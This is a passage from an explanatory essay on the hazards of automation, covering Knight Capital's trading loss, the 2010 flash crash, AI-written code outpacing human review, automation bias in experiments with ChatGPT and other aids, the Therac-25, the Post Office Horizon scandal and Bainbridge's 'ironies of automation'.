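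The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, as much as GAO thought the Navy's demand file wasted in a year (in 1970s dollars). A human trader who lost count of a customer's order would also have bought too much, but he could not have made four million trades before anyone stopped him. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, quotes Kirilenko and Lo's 2013 corollary to Murphy's law: "whatever can go wrong, will go wrong faster and bigger when computers are involved."

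Knight's loss only partly supports Wiener's argument. As he predicted, the machine acted faster than people could work out what it was doing. But the positions on their screens showed signs of trouble from the opening, and disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight also had more time to find the problem before the market opened. By then the defect in Power Peg was seven years old, the missed server had gone unnoticed for days, and the e-mails had been arriving for an hour and a half.

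### A crash without a programming mistake

Unlike Knight's case, which involved several plain mistakes, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 apparently required none. US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account given by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

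At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Traders use these futures on the S&P 500 share index to bet on the whole market or protect against a fall. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Under this rule, the program's sales could lead to more sales. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If they exchanged 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even if those traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, something like this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the first sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily. The extra volume made the fund's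 program sell faster.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of what they had offered at the start of the day. The disruption spread to individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

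The selling program did what its owner had set it to do, and as far as anyone has shown, so did the programs that traded with it. The owner's decision to sell without regard to price could be called an error, but it became dangerous only in combination with other traders' reactions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

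How far the sale caused the crash is still disputed. The market data firm Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that trade immediately at the best price on offer, while other researchers found that about half of its orders were of that kind. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe. Even if the fund's sale was only one of several causes, probably no one could have diagnosed the feedback between the programs in the 13 minutes before the market ran out of buyers.

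### Machines that stop machines

A computer, not a person, stopped the fall in the E-mini. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system detected that the next trades could push the price outside a set range and paused trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could be filled. An auction then set a new opening price, and the market began to recover. Staff slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from this pause.

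Wiener's argument is about the limits on what people can do once a machine is running. The best reply is that people can take as long as they like beforehand to decide what the machine must never do, then have a second machine enforce that limit at the speed of the first. But they must then know in advance what to measure.

A trading halt has to cover every place where people trade. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, including those of the consulting firm Accenture, but orders went on to other venues with fewer buyers, and one Accenture trade went through at a cent. This account comes from CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange and had an interest in showing that the trouble lay elsewhere. The venues later cancelled the most absurd trades, so at least those could be reversed.

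A halt must also last long enough to be useful. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* compares halts that followed company news. When trading resumed after five minutes of quotes, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. When it resumed the next day, after 90 minutes of quotes, volatility rose much less. This suggests that traders needed time to absorb the news, though the night in between may also have helped. Five seconds may have been enough for the E-mini because there was no news to absorb, only a shortage of buyers.

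Studies disagree about whether halts calm a market, which is hard to test because halts happen on turbulent days and the turbulence may continue regardless. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the rules that US exchanges adopted after the flash crash. They found that pauses helped traders arrive at a price but caused extra volatility afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility. They used the fact that Tokyo sets its limits in yen. A limit of 30 yen is 6 per cent of a 500-yen share but only about 4 per cent of a 700-yen share, so similar shares can differ in how easily they trigger a pause. The two markets' different rules may explain the different results. Neither study measured how much money a halt saves when the cause is a faulty program.

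A halt triggered by price would probably have caught only some of Knight's trades. The SEC found that in 37 of 154 stocks, Knight made up more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. A limit on the firm's total position would have suited the fault better. Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account that filled up that morning. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch a monitor that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

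An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The staff never asked what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not investigate further. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

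Two other safeguards come from software engineering, and Knight's experience with both was discouraging. In a staged release, a firm installs new code on a few machines first so that it can find faults while they can do little damage. This works only if those machines do the work that would expose a fault and someone compares their results. Knight released its code in stages over several days, but the exchange's scheme had not yet begun, so the servers presumably received none of the orders that would have triggered Power Peg. In any case, the faulty server was the one without the new code.

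Rollback, which can be automated, means returning to the previous version of a program when a new one malfunctions. It works only if the previous version is still safe. Knight's previous version was not safe, because incoming orders now carried a flag that the old code still read in the old way. When Knight's staff rolled back by hand, they made things worse, and an automatic rollback would have done so sooner. A case like Knight's cannot show how often staged releases and rollbacks succeed, because when they do, there is no disaster for a regulator to investigate.

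### Writing code faster than people review it

The simplest way to prevent Knight's loss would have been to have a second technician check the servers. Software firms normally have a similar check on code. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before the firm merges it into the product. AI tools now write code much faster than people do, but colleagues read it no faster than before.

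*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading because the keenest developers took up AI first.

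Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. The main estimate of its effect on an individual developer is a factor of about 1.5, and some other methods gave lower estimates. Whatever the cause, reviewers had more work, because the company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

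The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, leaving written comments on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from about 39 per cent. These percentages understate the growth in code that no person reviewed, because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

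The company's figures show no collapse in quality. It merged 85 per cent of pull requests, compared with 91 per cent before. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges more and the reviewing had changed. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share of all pull requests stayed flat or fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

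The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults, but poor evidence about the kind of fault that ruined Knight. A revert happens only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo it. Knight's 2005 change to Power Peg would have counted as a success in such figures for seven years. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate down. A steady rate still means more faults when output grows, and the paper estimates that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number. It also acknowledges that its measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

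This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI projects at 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for those with AI was typically only about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many AI tools at once, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before such tools were in use.

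Code review also differs from Knight's morning because a pull request does no harm while it waits, so a company can let the queue grow until people have read everything in it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the queue grew at first. Before the surge, 90% of the changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. This time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged changes, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, but only because the company let more code bypass the queue through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to test how well such automated reviewers find faults.

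## Wrong output trusted because a computer produced it

The claim about trust is that a wrong answer does more harm when people stop checking it because they trust its source. The wages office saw the storeman's cheque every Friday without questioning it. Similarly, code review is useful only if the reviewer would reject a bad change.

Suppose the office has a fixed chance *p* of questioning the wrong cheque each Friday. On average, the firm will issue 1/*p* wrong cheques before somebody questions one. If the office questions an odd figure in a clerk's handwriting half the time, the clerk's error costs an average of $280 over two cheques. If it questions the computer's figure only one time in ten, the same error costs $1,400 over ten cheques. The extra $1,120 comes entirely from the office's greater trust in the computer, since the computer makes no more mistakes than the clerk and makes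 them no faster.

To confirm the claim, evidence must show that people follow wrong output they could have caught, and that they follow it more readily than they would follow the same wrong answer from a person. Most experiments test only whether people follow the output.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it doesn't report, without using other available evidence. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, divides these mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the patient's chart shows a different one. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a nurse overlooks a dangerous dose because no alarm sounded.

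The philosophical article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, a difference that matters for blame. In the weak form, people never look at the evidence against the machine's output, though they easily could. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could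 be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41 per cent, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

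On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions. But they reported this feeling afterwards, so they may have been explaining their own behaviour.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and those without it to 83.68. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 1999 paper that the unaided students out-performed the others, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid raised the average score on the 88 ordinary events from 71.85 to 83.03 and lowered it on the 12 where it failed from about 11.8 to 5.6. At these rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation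 counts every mistake equally, whereas an airline would treat some as more serious than others.

Paying less attention when an aid is silent can be reasonable. Suppose that one moment in ten needs a response, and that the aid flags 94 per cent of those moments and gives no false alarms. When it is silent, the chance that a response is needed is less than 1 per cent, so it is sensible for a person with other work to attend to that work. Alberdi et al. (2009) therefore object to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it can misdescribe why people miss what an alerting system has not flagged, and that it leads organisations to prescribe training that does not address all the causes.

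A second experiment by Skitka supports them. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and tested several remedies. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a partner. The partner result casts doubt on the idea that a second technician would have saved Knight Capital, although the partners in the experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to do, while a technician checking eight servers could have given the servers his full attention.

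Experienced people make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

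### Wrong advice from language models

An AI assistant can explain its answers, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

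In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. People who asked for its help and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to ChatGPT also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent.

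The 79.8 per cent figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If ChatGPT had been right half the time, people with access to it would have scored about 51 per cent, still slightly better than people working alone. As with Skitka's aid, the benefit of the right answers outweighed the harm of the wrong ones.

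Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed that benefit by making the advice almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details of films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which people rarely describe online. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In one experiment, people without AI gave that answer 44 per cent of the time, while people who could ask for AI advice gave it 3 per cent of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

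The researchers then paid participants 10 cents for each right answer, took 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither for "I don't know". Under these rules, participants could expect to make money from an answer only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Even when the researchers repeated the rules before every question, people with AI got just 16 per cent of the questions right but said "I don't know" only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without AI. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

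Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and a model that would answer them wrong. More capable models often answered all but the hardest questions correctly. The experiments show how wrong advice affects people, but they don't measure how often people receive it.

Wrong output from a computer can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors were given six fictitious cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and about 70 per cent consulted the advice. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could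 not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Other studies of experts have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. The 7 per cent is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8 per cent, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common.

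The choice of participants and tasks may explain much of the difference between studies that find automation bias and those that do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing work like their own. Three of the nine also used such experts, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. People who know and care about a task are apparently more likely to check the computer's output.

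A more basic limitation is that these experiments compare a machine's wrong advice with either no advice or correct advice from a machine. To show that people trust an answer *because* a computer produced it, an experiment would have to give some participants the same wrong answer and tell them it came from a person.

### When people trust too little

People can also trust algorithms less than they trust other people, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In later work, the three found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent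 Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares language models' trust in algorithms with their trust in human experts.

The same people can follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them harder to mislead, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

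The two tendencies are easier to reconcile if trust depends on which mistakes people see. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's errors, but a student who follows a wrong prompt in a flight simulator may never learn that it was wrong, so the experience gives her no reason to trust the aid less. People also trust a machine too much when it is usually right and checking it is laborious, and too little when they have a firm opinion of their own and remember its last mistake.

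Evidence for this comes from another experiment by Shaw and Nave, who paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, 92 per cent compared with 88. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The payments may account for part of the improvement, since the experiment did not test them separately from the feedback.

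If this is right, the most dangerous machine is one that is usually correct and whose mistakes look like something else. The Therac-25's mistakes looked like ordinary side effects or an electric shock, and Horizon's looked like theft.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had replaced independent safety devices found on earlier models with software. Yet the company's first safety analysis left the software out, as *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out. When patients were hurt, investigators assumed the hardware was to blame and examined only that.

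At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator resumed the treatment, and did so again each time the machine stopped, but the patient had received a severe overdose. AECL could not reproduce the failure, suspected a faulty switch and modified its machines.

The machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September. In December a woman treated there developed parallel red stripes on her hip, but staff continued to treat her with the machine. AECL told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after the later accidents were understood. The September modification had made things worse in one respect, because it gave AECL a reason to think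 the problem was solved.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The software did not apply the correction to every part of the machine. The machine gave the patient an overdose, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed too small a dose. When she resumed treatment, it gave him a second overdose. AECL's engineers said the machine could not overdose anyone and suggested that the man had received an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction and another patient received an overdose. She and the hospital's physicist then worked out that the fault appeared only when she typed the correction fast enough.

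The operators had learned to disregard the computer's warnings because the machine stopped so often for harmless reasons. But both they and AECL trusted that it could not give a dangerous dose. That belief led people to discount evidence they could see on a patient's skin, which makes it closer to strong automation bias than to weak.

Trust was only part of the explanation. Radiation often reddens skin, so the staff at Yakima had an innocent explanation for what they saw. AECL also had a commercial interest in denying that its machine was dangerous, and it is unclear from these cases how much of its denial came from that interest and how much from sincere confidence in the software. A comparison with an earlier model, the Therac-20, shows the value of an independent check more clearly. The Therac-20 had the same software fault that caused the Tyler accidents, but its hardware safeguards shut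 off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses.

### Horizon and the legal presumption

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many Post Office branches, used it to record their transactions. Suppose a branch received £5,000 in cash and a software fault made Horizon record it twice. Horizon would then show £5,000 more cash than was in the safe, just as it would if the subpostmaster had taken £5,000.

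The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions and relied on Horizon's figures to do so. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Counts of about 900 include cases brought by other prosecutors. Many subpostmasters went to prison or lost their homes, and at least seven people died by suicide, according to Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026).

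The law had changed just as the prosecutions began. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred a computer's records from evidence unless the party relying on them could show two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate.
- The computer had been operating properly at all material times.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so without replacing it. Courts in England and Wales then fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, blames the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

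A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption that Horizon was working properly by showing that it had gone wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. A person accused on a bookkeeper's evidence can question the bookkeeper in court, but subpostmasters had no witness to question who knew of Horizon's faults and would admit them.

In 2019, in a case brought by a group of subpostmasters, the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable. The judgment came 19 years after the first prosecutions. More than 100 people then won appeals against their convictions. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that Parliament passed an act in 2024 to overturn most of the remaining convictions.

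Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept saying that Horizon's data was always accurate.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). One option was to make prosecutors show that their software was working properly, though the ministry noted that this could slow trials. The call for evidence closed that April. In September 2026 the government still listed it only as closed, which suggests that it had not yet published a decision. Some convictions also remain in doubt. Computer Weekly's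 *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with help from the Post Office, and was still reviewing the cases slowly in July 2026.

### Dishonesty or trust?

Many people would say that Horizon is a story about dishonesty, in which the computer was incidental. Evidence given to the inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of faults that subpostmasters could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. An employee who tells a court that a system works, knowing that it is unreliable, is not showing automation bias. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Justice warned that a new rule on computer evidence would not address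 deliberate failures to disclose.

The objection is largely right about the employees who knew of the faults, so Horizon is weak evidence about the psychology of trust. But concealment worked only because other people believed the computer. Magistrates, juries and some defence lawyers accepted an unexplained shortfall as proof of theft, often with no evidence of where the money had gone. If they had expected accounting software to make mistakes, they might have asked for its fault records, and the Post Office would have had to produce them or openly refuse.

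How much the legal presumption contributed is less clear. Solicitors Journal argues that the Post Office used it to win convictions. According to Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), nobody appears to have formally invoked it in the Horizon cases, though it still influenced them. Both could be true, since a prosecutor need not cite a presumption that the defence never challenges.

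An older Post Office program, Capture, offers a rough test of the stricter rule in section 69, which was still in force when subpostmasters used the program in the 1990s. A forensic analysis in 2024 found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture too had produced false shortfalls. In 1998 a court in Canterbury convicted Patricia Owen, a Capture user, of stealing £6,000. If the prosecution relied on Capture's records, the stricter rule did not protect her, perhaps because her lawyers, like most people then, had no reason to doubt a computer. Flinders counts 29 Capture prosecutions. As of February 2026, no court had overturned a Capture conviction, and the family of Owen, who died in 2003, were still waiting for the result of her appeal.

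## People who are no longer able to step in

Someone who distrusts a computer's answer may still need a better one. If the wages office refuses to hand over the storeman's cheque for $304, somebody has to work out what he is owed, and after years of computer-printed payrolls the staff may no longer know how.

The lost-skill argument claims that automation leaves people unable to do the machine's work when it fails. They recognize the failure, which automation bias would stop them from doing, and try to take over, but do it badly. The fault then takes longer to correct, and a clumsy rescue can do harm that the fault alone would not have done.

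### Pilots in the 1970s

Airlines met the problem early because their pilots moved between aircraft with very different amounts of automation. Earl Wiener (not Norbert Wiener) and Curry reviewed the evidence for NASA in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). Trainers had noticed that copilots lost some of their flying skill on wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots, and that the loss showed when they moved to simpler jets as captains. One training manager wrote that good copilots became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. His airline doubled these copilots' en-route training time.

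This evidence was thin because it consisted of trainers' impressions, and the manager was describing the copilots' attitude more than their ability. Wiener and Curry acknowledged that nobody had yet cited lost flying skill as a factor in any accident. They listed as open questions how quickly manual skills decline and how much practice would preserve them.

The accidents they described had other causes. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. While the crew struggled with the bulb, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began to spiral slowly down. An altitude alert sounded, but the crew never noticed the descent and flew into the Everglades. Earlier, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 had disengaged over the Atlantic with so little warning that the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.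 That crew had not been watching, but they could evidently still fly, since they pulled out of a steep spiral.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such worries into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where operators control a continuous process. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which typically means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

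Taking over requires practice. Research on process operators, which Edwards and Lees collected in a 1974 book, had compared how experienced and inexperienced people moved a process to a new level. Suppose a vessel has to be heated from 200 to 220 degrees (the temperatures are invented). An experienced operator opens the steam valve a little, waits, and closes it before the vessel reaches 220. An inexperienced one sees no immediate response, opens the valve further, overshoots to 235, then closes it too far and falls to 210. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends long enough only watching becomes an inexperienced one. When the temperature swings, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the valve.

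The operator also needs to work out what is wrong. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed for this only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by controlling plants manually, and that the next generation would lack this experience.

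Even an expert needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Because people take over when something has gone wrong, they are likely to have to take unusual actions. They should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make them less skilled and busier.

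Bainbridge thought operators would also fail if, instead of taking over, they only had to watch the computer and call for help. People are poor at watching for rare events, and making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also use more information than they do and decide faster than they can follow. If the firm installed it because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear which of its decisions a human should reject.

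Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in. Operators at a plant where alarms sound all day get that practice in the course of their work.

Much of this reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence for its central step was weaker than it looks. The studies of process control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. Bainbridge inferred that experienced operators become like inexperienced ones when they stop using their skills, but cited no measurements of the same operators before and after automation.

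### Attention, awareness and skill

People often say that an operator like this is "out of the loop", which can mean that he is no longer watching the process (*attention*), no longer knows what it is doing and why (*awareness*), or could no longer control it even if he were watching and knew (*skill*). An alarm can restore attention in a second, but awareness may take many minutes to recover and skill may take weeks of practice, so a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another.

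The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on attention, and Bainbridge cites his 1950 report. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Since they still caught nearly three-quarters of them, Bainbridge overstated the results in concluding that nobody can keep up an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But Mackworth's pointer took a double step several times every half hour, whereas a plant may run normally for months.

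*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested people's awareness during a navigation task. A computer program helped them with the task and then failed. People who had kept more control over the task understood the situation better, and those who understood it less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. The experiment was short, so forgotten skill is unlikely to explain the delay.

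Automation does not always reduce awareness, however. Bainbridge describes a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. But they reported planning in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The experiment did not test the same pilots before they had used automation, so it cannot show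 how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that Bainbridge was more right about the loss of thinking skills than about the loss of manual ones.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, gives a more complicated explanation than the view, held by many people, that the crash proves automation had made pilots forget how to fly.

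At 2:10:05 a.m., while the captain was resting, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the two copilots took over and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

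The original fault, a wrong airspeed reading, lasted at most 61 seconds on the display of the pilot flying and 29 seconds on the other pilot's. The engines worked throughout. If the crew had kept the nose and the thrust steady, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed advised, the aircraft should have flown on until the probes cleared.

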